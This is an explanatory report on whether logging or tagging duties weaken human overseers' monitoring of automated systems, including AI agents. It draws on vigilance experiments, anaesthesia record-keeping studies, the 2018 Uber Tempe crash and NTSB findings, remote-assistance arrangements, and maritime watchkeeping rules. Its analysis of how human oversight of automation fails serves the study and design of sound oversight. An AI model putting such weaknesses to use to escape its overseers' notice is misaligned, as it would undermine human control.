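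Micalizzi (1981), in *The Structure of Processing Resource Demands in Monitoring Automatic Systems*, had people detect system failures while doing a memory task, in which they decided whether a letter on the screen belonged to a set they had memorised. Micalizzi increased the difficulty of this task in two ways, by making the letters harder to perceive and by making the response more demanding. The perceptual load competed with failure detection, but there was no evidence that the response load did. If this holds for forms, small print and crowded menus would interfere with monitoring more than an awkward button. The result doesn't show how many failures people missed.

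The 1992 report by Parasuraman and colleagues includes another experiment that resembles deferred recording, where people make the record after the watch. In ten-minute blocks, a computer took over one of the three cockpit tasks while the participant did the other two by hand. Occasionally the computer performed slightly badly, for instance by letting the target drift. Participants were supposed to note these lapses and report them after the block, but the experimenters didn't ask for a report every time, so that people wouldn't concentrate on looking for lapses.

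People reported half of the lapses in tracking, 40 percent of those in gauge monitoring and 25 percent of those in fuel management. Each figure comes from only six people, and the figures don't show whether participants failed to notice the unreported lapses or forgot them by the end of the block. An employer reading a log written at the end of a shift would be unable to distinguish between the two for the same reason.

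### What people are told to put first

How much an added task impairs monitoring depends partly on which task people think matters more. Stasch and Mack tested this in *When automation fails* (2025), with 48 people and a newer version of the same kind of cockpit simulation. They told participants in some conditions that the weather was stormy and tracking came first, and in others that the weather was good and all tasks were equally important. After each trial, participants also got a score that rewarded them for moving their eyes between tasks as instructed.

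When tracking was the priority, people detected an average of 4.66 gauge signals instead of 5.37, a drop of 13 percent. They also responded correctly to 16 percent fewer radio messages and were slightly slower at both tasks. But their tracking was more accurate, including in the first two seconds after the automatic tracking failed and they had to take over.

At least in this simulation, people's detection of gauge signals depended more on the priority they believed tracking had than on whether they had to track at all. They detected 4.77 signals when they tracked by hand throughout and 5.22 when the computer did all the tracking. The gauges were not automated, so Stasch and Mack measured ordinary divided attention rather than complacency about the gauges.

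A model described by Wickens and colleagues helps to explain these results. It predicts where people look from how conspicuous a display is, how much effort it takes to look there, how often they expect something to happen there and how much it matters to them. Most of these factors draw attention to a form, because it pops up in front of the overseer, always needs an answer, and may prompt a supervisor to complain if it is left blank. The overseer has little reason to look at a system that almost never fails, except that a failure would be very serious. An employer could shift some attention back to the system by accepting incomplete forms, which would lose some data but require no new equipment.

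### How often the automation fails

The experiments give little support for the expectation that people check unreliable automation more often and so catch more of its failures. In the 1992 experiment with constant reliability, people whose computer missed seven faults in ten minutes did no better than people whose computer missed two. But the 24 participants were split between several conditions, so each of these groups had perhaps six people, too few to detect anything but a large difference.

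In *Detecting Automation Failures in a Simulated Supervisory Control Environment* (Foroughi, Sibley and colleagues, 2019), 96 people supervised three automated displays at once, which were 70, 85 and 95 percent reliable. They detected failures about equally well on all three, and eye tracking showed that they divided their attention almost evenly. Foroughi and colleagues conclude that people who watch several automated displays tend to form one level of trust for the whole system. If so, someone who supervises several AI agents may not watch the least reliable one more closely, but this is a guess, because the displays had little in common with AI agents.

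Participants also detected fewer failures under a high workload than under a low one. They overlooked the automation's misses about 2.5 times as often as its false alarms, because a false alarm draws attention while a miss leaves the display looking normal. A data collection duty that starts with a prompt from the system could have the same weakness, since the overseer would examine the events the system had flagged and have less time to look for the ones it had not.

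In the 1992 experiment, people whose computer alternated between reliable and unreliable periods caught more failures than people whose computer was always unreliable. This suggests that the danger is greatest when a system has behaved the same way for months, which is also when an employer is most likely to decide that the overseer has time for paperwork.

### From the simulator to the job

Even the more reliable computer in the 1992 experiment left a failure for the participant to catch every five minutes on average. Failures would be 1,920 times as rare for an overseer whose system needs an intervention once in 20 eight-hour shifts, or every 160 hours. Parasuraman and colleagues warned that complacency could still be a problem with automation that is 99 percent reliable or better, and detection probably gets worse as failures get rarer. We can't work out how much worse from an experiment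 that compared two failures per ten minutes with seven.

Steering a target with a joystick takes up attention for the whole session, but a form does so only occasionally. A form that takes 15 seconds and opens twelve times an hour would occupy the overseer for three minutes of each hour. If critical events came at random, about 5 percent would begin during an entry. But if four in ten followed within seconds of the odd behaviour that triggers the form, more than 40 percent would begin during an entry. The laboratory tasks therefore probably overstate how much a form impairs monitoring on average and understate how much it does so just after something has gone wrong.

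Unlike recording, steering can also give people information about the system. Micalizzi describes an experiment by Wickens and Kessel in which people detected changes in a system faster and more accurately when they controlled it than when they watched an autopilot control it. Eprath and Curry found the opposite in a simulated landing, where pilots noticed a failure faster on the axis they were only monitoring. One proposed explanation is that people who only monitor do better when steering demands a lot of attention. Filling in a form could distract overseers as a second task without giving them a feel for the controls, which might have helped them detect changes.

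Many of the participants were students, and people may miss somewhat less with practice. In the 1992 experiment where the computer took over one task at a time, people monitored the gauges more accurately when they didn't have to do the tracking, but this advantage shrank over four blocks, presumably because they learned to do both. But experts become complacent too, so an experienced overseer might fill in the form with little effort and still check the system too rarely.

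Missing a fault also had no consequences in these simulations, where the gauge reset itself. Real overseers have more reason to catch faults, so they might be more careful. The time they have to react also varies widely. An AI agent's mistaken edit may stay reversible for hours, so a four-second delay wouldn't matter, but a safety driver who reacts four seconds late may already have hit someone.

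The condition without an added task may be the hardest to reproduce outside the laboratory. Experiment participants who have only gauges to watch will mostly watch them. In *Effect of partially automated driving on mental workload, visual behavior and engagement*, Vasta and Biondi (2025) pooled studies of partially automated cars and found that drivers were more likely to look away from the road and take up other activities when the automation was on. Removing a logging duty may therefore improve monitoring less than the cockpit experiments suggest, because some overseers will find something else to do.

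## When does a recording task keep an overseer alert?

Overseers who have nothing to do but watch may daydream or pick up a phone. An employer could argue that writing a short log entry every few minutes would keep them awake and bring their attention back to the system. Researchers have tested parts of this argument with quiz questions, alarms and conversation, and hospitals have tested it with a real recording duty by replacing handwritten anaesthesia charts with automatic ones.

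### Too little to do, or too much

Whether an added task should help depends on why people miss more signals as a watch goes on. According to underload theories, the cause is monotony. In one version, people become drowsy because rare signals give them too little stimulation. In another, called mindlessness, they stop directing their attention deliberately when nothing prompts them to, and their thoughts drift. According to overload theories, watching is hard work that gradually uses up the mental resources it requires.

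Mishler and Chen, in *Boring but Demanding*, cite evidence for both theories. Measurements of heart rate and breathing during long watches suggest that people become less aroused as their performance declines. But people also rate these tasks as demanding and stressful, and their performance tends to decline more when the task is harder. Grier, Warm and colleagues (2003), in *The Vigilance Decrement Reflects Limitations in Effortful Attention, Not Mindlessness*, used ratings of workload and stress to test the mindlessness theory and rejected it. Such ratings don't show which theory is right, because staying with a boring task can itself take a lot of effort.

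If overseers miss signals because they have too little to do, an added task should improve detection, and an engaging task should improve it more. Any added task should make detection worse if the cause is overload, especially a visual task. A third theory, proposed by Thomson and colleagues in 2015, allows for both outcomes. It holds that daydreaming also uses mental resources, so a brief task could help by displacing a daydream that would have used more.

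### Questions for the driver

Mishler and Chen tested these predictions on 117 students with driving licences. The students watched a 45-minute video of a drive in a partially automated car, in which 1,350 vehicles passed in the opposite lane, about one every two seconds. They pressed the space bar whenever a vehicle crossed the centre line, which happened 68 times.

One group of students only watched. In the other two groups, a recorded voice asked eight yes-or-no questions at unpredictable moments. Some got general knowledge questions, such as whether January is the first month of the year. Others got questions about the road, such as whether the speed limit was 55 miles per hour, and had to look for the answer.

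Students who answered general knowledge questions detected 98.0 percent of the hazards, compared with 94.5 percent in each of the other groups. On average, they missed between one and two hazards in 45 minutes, while the other groups missed between three and four. The groups had similar false alarm rates. Response times rose from 1.03 seconds in the first quarter of the drive to 1.11 seconds in the last, and neither kind of question reliably prevented this.

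Neither boredom nor overload alone explains these results. If the students had only been bored, the road questions should have helped too, and if they had only been overloaded, both kinds of question should have done harm. Mishler and Chen conclude that boredom and overload both contribute, and that the effort of looking for the answers cancelled the benefit of the road questions. That explanation is incomplete, though, because they never asked a question while a hazardous vehicle was passing. Looking for a speed sign can't have directly made a student miss a hazardous vehicle, so any harm must have lasted beyond the question.

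The road questions are the closer comparison for a data collection duty, because the students had to inspect the scene and report on it. The questions neither helped nor harmed. But the students gave one-word answers, which a researcher wrote down. The experiment also ruled out any overlap between answers and hazards, and that overlap is what matters most in a real log.

Conversation may also help on a dull drive. *Potential benefits and costs of concurrent task engagement to maintain vigilance*, by Atchley and Chan, describes a simulator experiment in which some people did a verbal task throughout the drive, some did it only late in the drive, and some never did it. The task improved steering and lane keeping when vigilance was lowest. But drivers can keep their lane using peripheral vision, so steadier steering doesn't show that they would notice a hazard sooner.

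*Benefits and Cost of Dual-Tasking in a Vigilance Task* (Chan, 2008) reports that, in a simulated drive with thirty students, those who talked kept their lane more steadily late in the drive but remembered fewer of the billboards they had passed. In a separate laboratory vigilance task, people who talked from the start raised an average of 2.35 false alarms in the first period, compared with 0.6 among people who didn't talk, and took 617 milliseconds to respond instead of 531. In the second period the groups did about equally well, mainly because the people who had not been talking had slowed down. Chan concluded that the benefit of a second task might not outweigh its drawbacks. If the same is true of logging, it would do most harm at the start of a shift, when overseers are still alert and have little to gain from it.

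### Catching the lapse

An added task might help more if it came just as a person's attention lapsed. *Vigilance Decrements in a Sustained Attention Task* (French, Carretta and Flach, 2011) describes an experiment in which St. John and Risser tested this in 2007. For 45 minutes, people looked for a truck icon that was slightly larger than the others. Whenever they missed one, they either heard a ring tone or had to rearrange three or four spoken digits in their heads. Misses fell by about 30 percent compared with a session without interruptions, and the people whose detection had declined most in that session improved most.

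The ring tone worked as well as the digit tasks, although people found it more frustrating. The benefit therefore seems to have come from the interruption rather than the mental work. The digit tasks also interfered with detecting targets that appeared during them. An employer who wants this benefit could play a chime instead of requiring a form.

Unlike experimenters, employers usually don't know when someone has missed a target. In 2009, St. John and Risser used eye, head and brain-wave measurements to detect inattention, rather than inferring it from missed targets. Eighteen people did a demanding extra task either when the measurements indicated inattention or at random times. They missed 17 percent fewer targets when the task was tied to inattention than when it came at random times. The timing therefore mattered, but both conditions included the task, so the comparison can't show whether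 people would have done just as well without it.

French and colleagues looked for a task that would work on a fixed schedule, without sensors. Sixteen employees at a US Air Force base watched two simulated video feeds of city junctions for eleven kinds of suspicious behaviour. Neither an alarm nor a mental task reliably improved their detection. In *Combating Vigilance Decrements in a Sustained Attention Task*, Carretta and French (2012) then tried a schedule that resembled the timing of the sensor-triggered tasks and again found no benefit. They doubt that such tasks would help much in real jobs, especially when the tasks aren't tied to signs of inattention.

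It's unclear whether the schedule was the reason. St. John and Risser's targets came three times a minute and stayed on screen for 0.4 seconds, while those in the 2011 videos came once every two and a half minutes and usually stayed for about 11 seconds. A person whose mind wanders for five seconds could still catch most of the 2011 targets. The 2011 experiment was also small, with about eight people in each intervention group and some 18 targets per session, so it could easily have failed to detect a 30 percent reduction in missed targets. And Mishler and Chen's general knowledge questions helped even though they came at random. Giving people a task when their attention lapses probably makes the task more useful, but the evidence that a scheduled task keeps people alert is too mixed to rely on.

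### Four hours with little to do

The argument for giving overseers extra work also draws on a study of supervision with a much lower workload. In *Assessing the Impact of Low Workload in Supervisory Control*, Hart (2010) had thirty people each supervise four simulated unmanned vehicles for four hours. The vehicles searched for and tracked targets, and destroyed hostile ones with the participant's approval. Participants sat three to a room, each running a separate mission, with snacks, magazines and internet access.

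The mission required the operators to act for only 1.87 percent of the session, or about four and a half minutes. On average they kept themselves busy for 11.4 percent of it, or 27 minutes, mostly by ordering extra searches and revising the vehicles' plans. They were still distracted from the mission for 44 percent of the session.

People who did more were quicker to find targets and destroy hostile ones. But their vehicles tracked targets less well, apparently because these people kept interrupting the automatic planner. They also answered the command centre's questions about the mission less accurately. Answering those questions was the part of the job most like a reporting duty.

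*Boredom and Distraction in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Supervisory Control* (Mastracchio, Cummings and colleagues, 2013) reports that four of the five best performers were distracted for more than a third of the time. The best performer concentrated on the mission for 75 percent of the session. The runner-up was distracted for 37 percent of it, largely by a two-hour political debate, but turned back to the screen about 42 times an hour during the debate. In MIT News' *Driving drones can be a drag*, Cummings suggests that occasional busywork might help keep operators engaged.

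The experiment didn't test that suggestion, because participants weren't assigned busywork but chose how much extra to do. The more conscientious ones may have found more to do and also performed better for other reasons. Their extra work was also part of the mission, unlike filling in most forms. Participants who concentrated more tended to score better, although the correlation was only marginally significant. The runner-up's result may therefore show only that looking back often enough can make up for distraction.

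A follow-up experiment tried to teach people the runner-up's habit. In *Using Variable-Rate Alerting to Counter Boredom in Human Supervisory Control*, Mkrtchyan, Macbeth and colleagues tested nine people in two four-hour sessions, one with chimes to make them switch their attention. The chimes didn't improve their scores, and some people found them confusing because they were already paying attention. Participants were distracted for only 12 percent of the time on average, so there was little to improve. The most distracted person seemed to follow the chimes, and scored above the group's average with them and below it without them. But this person's own score was lower in the session with chimes, which was also their first.

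### Writing down what you are watching

Recording what a system does might keep an overseer more alert than a quiz or a chime, because it requires looking at the system. Mishler and Chen describe an air traffic control experiment by Pop and colleagues (2012) in which people clicked on each aircraft as it entered the airspace. The vigilance decrement disappeared when people had this duty. A click is about as short as a log entry can be, and it drew people's eyes to the aircraft they were supposed to monitor. Every aircraft needed a click, so the clicks did not pile up when something went wrong.

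During an operation, an anaesthetist watches readings such as the patient's heart rate and blood pressure and traditionally copies them onto a paper chart. Newer systems record the readings directly from the monitors. Tse, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Comparison of the Effects of Automated and Manual Record Keeping*, recount a warning from 1986 that anaesthetists might pay less attention to their patients if they no longer had to read the numbers and write them down. The paper's findings concern a real recording duty, but they apply only in part to other overseers because a patient isn't an automated system.

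Two studies found no significant difference in recall between anaesthetists who kept records by hand and those who used automatic records. In *Effect of automatic record keeping on vigilance and record keeping time* (Allard, Dzwonczyk and colleagues, 1995), an examiner entered the operating room unannounced during 55 operations and asked the anaesthetist to turn away from the monitors and recall eight current readings. In *Anesthesia recordkeeping* (Davis, Green and colleagues, 2012), 214 nurse anaesthetists tried to recall ten facts about a patient in their care, such as the highest heart rate. These results count quite strongly against the 1986 warning, because a memory test should favour people who have been writing the numbers down.

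Detection tests gave similar results. Tse and colleagues cite a 1995 study by Loeb in which anaesthetists' vigilance was unaffected when machines or assistants kept the record. Weinger, Herndon and Gaba, in *The effect of electronic record keeping and transesophageal echocardiography on task distribution*, timed how long trainees took to notice an alarm light during heart surgery. The type of record made no significant difference. The test could pick up a loss of attention, though, because trainees took 57 seconds to notice the light before they had inserted the patient's breathing tube and 31 seconds afterwards, and they were also slower while using an ultrasound probe to examine the heart.

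Tse and colleagues ran a randomised trial in which twenty anaesthetists in Hong Kong, some with an automatic record and some without, took over the anaesthetic in a simulated leg amputation for 45 minutes. They had to notice six sounds from a suction tube, which can be a sign of bleeding. Both groups detected 56.7 percent of the sounds. The anaesthetists with the automatic record rated their workload at 34 out of 100, compared with 47 for the others, and their charts were more complete, with a median score of 100 percent compared with 75 percent.

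With ten people in each group and large differences between individuals, the identical detection rates are compatible with a true difference of up to about 30 percentage points in either direction. The participants normally used automatic records and had to relearn charting by hand, which may have made the paper chart seem more of a burden. Copying down blood pressure gives nobody a reason to listen for a suction tube, so this test could show distraction by the chart more easily than any benefit from it.

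None of these comparisons shows how anaesthetists would perform with no recording duty, because automatic systems still need attention. In the operations that Allard and colleagues studied, anaesthetists spent 14.1 percent of their time keeping records by hand and 12.4 percent with the automatic system, a difference that could be due to chance. In the Hong Kong simulation, data entry fell from 34 to 26 percent of the time that the researchers classified when anaesthetists used an automatic system.

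Professionals still disagree about whether handwritten or digital records better help them stay alert. In the interviews for *Anaesthesia personnels’ perspectives on digital anaesthesia information management systems*, ten people said that the digital system reduced vigilance by taking the focus off the patient, while four said the same of writing by hand. The veterinary guidelines *Anaesthesia for pigs, sheep, goats and cattle involved in biomedical research* say that keeping records by hand takes longer than using an automatic system but promotes focus on the animal. The measurements don't support a large effect either way. Employers who want a handwritten log should probably justify it by its value as a record rather than by the hope that it keeps people alert.

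### When the benefit outweighs the cost

Added tasks have helped mainly when people had little else to do. Answering general knowledge questions improved detection on a monotonous drive, whereas people in the cockpit experiments missed more failures when they had other work. An overseer's workload can change within minutes, so a duty that helps when little is happening may become dangerous when several things happen at once.

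A recording task about the system isn't necessarily safer than an unrelated task. Clicking on aircraft helped, but answering questions about the road did not, although both tasks concerned what people were watching. Where people had to look may explain the difference. Mishler and Chen asked about signs and other objects on the right-hand side of the road, while the hazards came from the opposite lane. If so, labelling the live image directly should do less harm than using a menu beside it, even if both record the same information.

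Asking overseers to justify a label could make them examine the evidence more carefully. But the evidence concerns an event that has already happened, so they may watch the system less closely for the next few seconds while they work on the label. Knowing that someone will read the record could also make overseers more careful, provided the reader checks the footage for events they missed. If the reader only checks that the form is complete, overseers have a reason to prioritise filling it in over watching the system.

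Timing matters because the added tasks that helped mostly didn't coincide with critical events. Mishler and Chen timed their questions to avoid the hazards, but an employer can't do this without knowing when hazards will occur. Anaesthetists can postpone an entry while they deal with a problem, which may be one reason handwritten charts did no measurable harm. Overseers who have to answer a prompt from the system immediately can't postpone their response.

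The more an entry improves alertness, the longer it can take before it does more harm than good. Suppose a form works as well as the general knowledge questions, a generous assumption, and reduces misses between entries from 5.5 to 2.0 percent. Suppose also that the overseer misses every critical event that occurs during an entry. The form then does net harm if more than about 3.6 percent of critical events occur during entries. If critical events occur at random times, eight entries in 45 minutes can take about 12 seconds each before reaching that limit. The entries would have to be shorter if critical events tended to follow the behaviour that makes the form open.

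## What happened when Uber gave its safety drivers the event tagger's job?

Until autumn 2017, Uber's self-driving test cars carried two people. A safety driver sat behind the wheel, watched the road and took over when the car made a mistake. An event tagger sat in the passenger seat with a laptop and made notes for the engineers about anything unusual. Uber then removed the event tagger and gave the tagging to the safety driver. About five months later, on the night of 18 March 2018, one of the cars killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, had been looking down for most of the previous six seconds.

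Investigators from the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) obtained records showing that Vasquez wasn't tagging anything at the time of the crash. For a few weeks in 2018, it had seemed possible that her data collection duty caused the death. If merging the two jobs contributed to the crash, it more likely did so by leaving her alone in the car.

### From a laptop to a tablet

According to Wired's *‘I’m the Operator’* (2022), the safety driver called out cyclists, pedestrians and stop signs, and the tagger checked on the laptop whether the car had detected them. If the driver had to take over, the tagger wrote up the problem. The person in the passenger seat also called out road signs, helped with navigation and kept in touch with the base, according to the NTSB's *Operations Factors Group Chairman’s Factual Report*.

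Uber merged the jobs after fitting a tablet in the middle of the dashboard. According to the NTSB's final report on the crash, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), drivers could tag an odd action by the self-driving system, a fault with the equipment inside the car, or something outside it, such as a stopped school bus. While the car was moving, the tablet accepted only tags that took one or two touches. Uber told drivers to tag an event as soon as they safely could.

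When a driver took over from the system, two icons appeared on the tablet for ten seconds, one for potentially hazardous situations and one for all others. Drivers were supposed to press one if possible, then report the details to a supervisor only after pulling over or finishing the route.

This was a light recording duty, because drivers didn't have to type and could leave the explanation until later. But the icons appeared just when the driver most needed to watch the road, and they stayed up for ten seconds. At 45 miles an hour, the top speed in these tests, a car covers about 200 metres in that time. Drivers could ignore the icons, but nobody seems to have measured how often they did, or how long they looked away from the road when they tagged an event.

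Uber told the NTSB that it merged the two jobs because this allowed it to run more test cars, and because the tablet had made tagging simple enough for one person to do both. A spokeswoman explained the change differently to CityLab (2018), saying that Uber could annotate each intervention from the car's logs after the car returned to base. If so, it's hard to see why drivers still had to tag events on the road. Perhaps the engineers wanted to know when the driver thought the car had behaved oddly, which the logs might not show. According to Wired, some employees heard that Uber wanted to spread its labour costs over more miles, but Uber denied that cost was a factor.

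Several staff members disliked the change. Jonathan Barentine, who trained safety drivers in Tempe, told Wired that his colleagues in training were "very uneasy" about it. He said that companies typically send drivers out alone only with more mature software, which needs fewer interventions. Five days before the crash, Robbie Miller, an operations manager in Uber's self-driving truck division, urged executives and lawyers by email to put a second person back in every car.

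Two former safety drivers told CityLab that the tagger had helped keep them alert on shifts of eight to ten hours, often spent repeating the same loop. One of them, Ryan Kelley, said that taggers also watched the pavements for people who might step into the road. Uber replied that the tagger's job had only ever been to take notes, and that safety was the driver's responsibility. Both could be right, since taggers could do more in practice than their formal job required. Uber had arranged for the note-taking to continue without a tagger, but had made no arrangements to replace the other help taggers gave.

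### The last nineteen minutes

The car's cabin camera recorded Vasquez throughout the drive. The NTSB found that while the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34 percent of the time, or nearly 11 minutes out of 31.5, looking down towards the bottom of the centre console. Her longest look down lasted 26.5 seconds, one loop before the crash and on the same stretch of road. In roughly the last three minutes she looked down 23 times, seven of them for at least three seconds.

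The self-driving system performed badly too. It detected Herzberg but never classified her as a pedestrian, and it discarded the record of where she had been whenever it reclassified her. Uber had also designed it to wait one second before braking hard, to avoid reacting to false alarms and to give the driver time to take over.

| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| About 6 | Vasquez looks down |
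| 5.6 | The system first detects Herzberg and classifies her as a vehicle |
| 3.9 | The car comes out of a curve, and Herzberg is where an attentive driver would normally look |
| About 2 | Last chance to stop before reaching her by braking as hard as possible |
| 1.2 | The system recognises an emergency and begins its one-second wait |
| About 1 | Vasquez looks up |
| 0.2 | The system sounds a warning and plans to slow down gradually |
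| 0.02 | Vasquez starts to steer away |

The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start responding in time to prevent the crash.

The idea that tagging had distracted Vasquez came from her own first account. The NTSB's *Preliminary Report*, published in May 2018, records her statement that she had been monitoring the self-driving system's interface and hadn't used either of her phones until she called 911. It also says that Uber expected drivers to monitor messages on that interface and tag events, so a reader could easily connect her account with tagging. However, the report states that there were no diagnostic messages at the time of the crash, so she had none to deal with.

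In June, the Tempe police released Hulu records showing that the safety driver's account had been streaming *The Voice*, a television talent show. The records contradicted what she had told federal investigators about her phones, according to Bloomberg News' *Uber's 'safety driver' was watching 'The Voice' before self-driving crash* (2018). The NTSB later established that the streaming covered the whole drive.

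The tablet's data are the strongest evidence against the early interpretation. About 19 minutes before the crash, Vasquez got an alert that the self-driving system was disengaging. Three seconds later she took over, and within 13 seconds of the alert she had tagged the event and switched the system back on. She didn't touch the tablet again, and it displayed nothing that required her to. It also showed the route, so she could have looked at it without touching it, but the camera recorded her looking towards the bottom of the console, below the tablet.

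### A second account

Four years later, her lawyers offered another explanation in *Demand For Dismissal*, a letter to the county prosecutors (Kratter and Morrison, 2022). They argued that Vasquez had only been listening to the programme, from a personal phone on the passenger seat. They wrote that the phone by her right knee was her work phone, and that she was looking at it because Uber required drivers to monitor a stream of messages from headquarters on Slack, a workplace chat service. They added that Uber encouraged drivers to listen to shows or podcasts to stay alert.

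The streaming records can't settle this, because they would look the same whether Vasquez was watching or listening. Her lawyers argued that the cabin video did, because her two phones had cases of different colours. However, she had told the NTSB in 2018 that her work phone was on the passenger seat and her personal phone was in her purse. That conflicts with the later account, as does her statement that she was using the tablet just before the crash.

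Newsday's *The backup driver in the 1st death by a fully autonomous car* (2023) reports that the safety driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in July 2023 and received three years of supervised probation. There was no trial, and the plea did not establish which phone she was looking at.

In both accounts, the driver wasn't tagging. But if the second account is correct, she was distracted by work, possibly work once done by the person in the passenger seat, who used to communicate with the base. An employer who merges two jobs may plan carefully for the main task, as Uber did with its one-touch tags, but give less thought to the smaller ones.

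### An extra task and an empty seat

Combining the two jobs gave the driver an extra task and removed the second person from the car. The NTSB criticised both changes. It pointed out that the driver now had to look away from the road occasionally to use the tablet, and no longer had a tagger to spot hazards they missed and remind them of what the job was.

Tagging played little part in this drive. The NTSB describes one tag that Vasquez made on the road, and even if it took her five seconds, she spent more than a hundred times as long looking at the bottom of the console. This doesn't show that tagging was harmless across the fleet. A driver on a difficult route might have tagged something every few minutes, and the experiments on divided attention suggest that some hazards would have appeared while the driver looked away to tag, though we can't tell how many from the Tempe data.

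Tagging may also have made phone use harder to catch. A driver with a tablet on the dashboard has a legitimate reason to look down, so a supervisor watching the cabin video can't always tell whether a glance is part of the job. The crash investigators could compare the video with the tablet's logs and the streaming records, but an ordinary spot check would probably have relied on the video alone. However, Uber seldom made such checks, and the NTSB found no evidence that anyone had reviewed Vasquez's videos before the crash.

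The evidence that drivers behaved differently when alone comes mostly from drivers Uber had fired for using their phones. Adam Caplinger, a driver in Pittsburgh, told Wired that he took a photo at a red light on his first day alone in the car, and reported himself. Managers then showed him video of him still typing after the car had moved off, which he didn't remember doing. Uber fired Flavio Beltran, who had designed its poster against using phones at the wheel, for photographing a plane's vapour trail. Both said they wouldn't have used their phones with a second person in the car.

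They have an obvious reason to blame the company. Still, it's plausible that people are less likely to pick up a forbidden phone when a colleague is sitting next to them, and Caplinger's lapse came on his first day without one. The disciplinary records are little help in testing this. Uber identified 18 drivers who had broken the phone rule between April 2017 and February 2018, a period that spans the merger, but the NTSB gives no separate totals for the two arrangements. Even if it did, the number caught would depend on how often managers checked and how often colleagues reported each other.

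Other things changed at about the same time. Uber stopped carrying passengers in its test cars in November 2017, so drivers lost the passengers' company as well. The cars were also improving. One of the drivers who spoke to CityLab said he could go an hour or two without having to take over, which made it tempting to look away. Each of these changes could have increased phone use even without the merger.

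A tagger might have saved Herzberg, but seems more likely to have done so by keeping Vasquez off the phone than by shouting a warning. To stop the car before it reached Herzberg, Vasquez had to brake within 1.9 seconds of leaving the curve. That is very little time for a tagger to look up from the laptop, notice Herzberg and shout, and for Vasquez to look up and react. But a slightly late shout could still have helped, because the car might not have needed to stop completely. Uber had disabled Volvo's own emergency braking while its self-driving system was in control. When Volvo later simulated the crash with that braking on, it started 1.4 seconds before impact, and in 17 of 20 variations the car slowed enough for Herzberg to get clear.

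### The Board's findings and the return to two people

The NTSB determined that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the self-driving system because her personal phone visually distracted her throughout the trip. The contributing factors it listed included Uber's poor risk assessment, ineffective supervision of drivers and lack of measures against automation complacency. It also listed Arizona's weak oversight of testing and the fact that Herzberg was impaired by drugs and crossed away from a crosswalk.

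The NTSB addressed the merger in its other findings, not in that statement of cause. It concluded that the tablet had simplified the work, but that removing the second person put greater demands on the driver and took away a safeguard. It added that removing that person made Uber's weak supervision more harmful. So the NTSB considered the merger a mistake but did not find that tagging caused the death.

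The NTSB described Vasquez's prolonged distraction as "a typical effect of automation complacency". That fits her experience of the route, which she had completed 73 times under the system's control and Uber's fleet had driven about 50,000 times. But boredom or the work messages her lawyers described could also explain why she looked at a phone. Whatever the reason, Uber couldn't rely on one unsupervised person to keep watching.

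Uber resumed testing in December 2018 with two people in every car. The driver now only watched and took over when necessary, while the person in the passenger seat tagged events and acted as a second lookout. Uber limited time behind the wheel to four hours a shift, with a compulsory break after two. It also installed a camera system that sounded a chime and alerted a supervisor when the driver looked away from the road for several seconds. Such a system is easier to use when the driver has nothing to record, because it doesn't need an exception for glances at a tablet.

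The NTSB concluded that the second person and the new cameras began to address the failures in supervision. We can't tell how much either helped, because Uber had also turned Volvo's emergency braking back on, rewritten the software and confined its tests to a one-mile loop at no more than 25 miles an hour. Any of these changes would have made a fatal crash less likely.

### Test drivers and remote assistants in 2026

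Uber adopted its two-person rule in response to a death, so the rule isn't a reliable guide to what other companies do. Some still put a person in the car, while others run cars with nobody at the wheel and employ remote assistants, who help from an office. In February 2026, US senator Edward Markey wrote to Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox to ask about these assistants. His office published the answers in *Remote Back Seat Operators*, which doesn't cover how test drivers divide watching from recording, or whether remote assistants have to label the requests they handle.

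It describes a different kind of oversight from the one in Tempe. Remote assistants step in when a car can't proceed or its system is uncertain how to. They generally give guidance or approve a plan while the car still drives itself, although Tesla's assistants can drive a car remotely at up to 10 miles an hour. Someone who answers requests doesn't have to watch for long periods for a rare event, so the vigilance decrement should matter less. But this arrangement relies on the car's system to recognise when it needs help. In Tempe, Uber's system recognised the emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact, which would have been too late for a remote assistant to help.

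If assistants have to fill in a form after each request, the main risk is probably that the next car has to wait. Companies told the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey that a signal takes an average of 100 to 300 milliseconds to travel one way between car and assistant. Waymo's figure for its overseas assistants was 250 milliseconds, and a form that took 15 seconds would delay an answer by 60 times as long. Several companies said their cars are often designed to reach a safe state, typically by pulling over, when they can't get a timely response. A delay would therefore usually lead to a stopped car rather than a collision, provided the car can find somewhere safe to stop.

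A remote assistant who is still thinking about the last form they filled in might also give a bad answer. The Markey report cites an NTSB investigation of a Waymo car that illegally passed a school bus after relying on incorrect information from a remote assistant, though the report doesn't suggest that a recording duty was to blame. How much time assistants have for such duties depends on how often they receive requests for help from cars, which all seven companies refused to disclose.

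## Which safety rules keep watching and recording apart?

Uber could decide whether its safety drivers should also tag events. Shipping companies, airlines, nuclear plants and many swimming pools have less freedom, because safety rules limit what else they can ask a person on watch to do. These rules were not written with AI in mind, and they differ in which duties they forbid and how much recording they allow. The EU's AI Act does cover people who supervise AI systems, and it requires the machine to do much of the recording, but it sets no similar limit on the overseer's other duties.

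### The lookout and the ship's log

The International Maritime Organization, a UN agency, adopted a convention on seafarers' training and watchkeeping in 1978. The convention's code, usually called the STCW Code, requires that a lookout be able to give the task full attention, and that "no other duties shall be undertaken or assigned which could interfere". This binds both the lookout and whoever gives the lookout orders. The quoted wording appears in the Australian Maritime Safety Authority's *Watchkeeping Standards* (2013), which reprints the code with its 2010 amendments, and in the National Maritime Center's *Standards Regarding Watchkeeping*, an older version of the code.

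The code builds on the 1972 collision regulations, which require every ship to keep a proper lookout. The code separates this duty even from steering, so the person at the helm doesn't count as the lookout, except on small ships with a clear view all round from the wheel.

The officer in charge of the watch has weaker protection from extra work. Nobody may give the officer duties that would interfere with safe navigation, but the code requires a record of the ship's movements during the watch without specifying who keeps it. The ship needs a separate lookout after dark, but in daylight the officer may be the only lookout if this is clearly safe and help can reach the bridge immediately. The code therefore seems to let one person watch the sea and write the log in those conditions.

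On ships with a separate chartroom, the officer may go in briefly for essential navigational work, after checking that it is safe and that the lookout continues. The officer therefore chooses when to go in, unlike a test driver who has to answer a prompt. The code also includes a warning that, with automatic steering, it is "highly dangerous" to let a situation develop until an officer without assistance has to break off the lookout to take emergency action.

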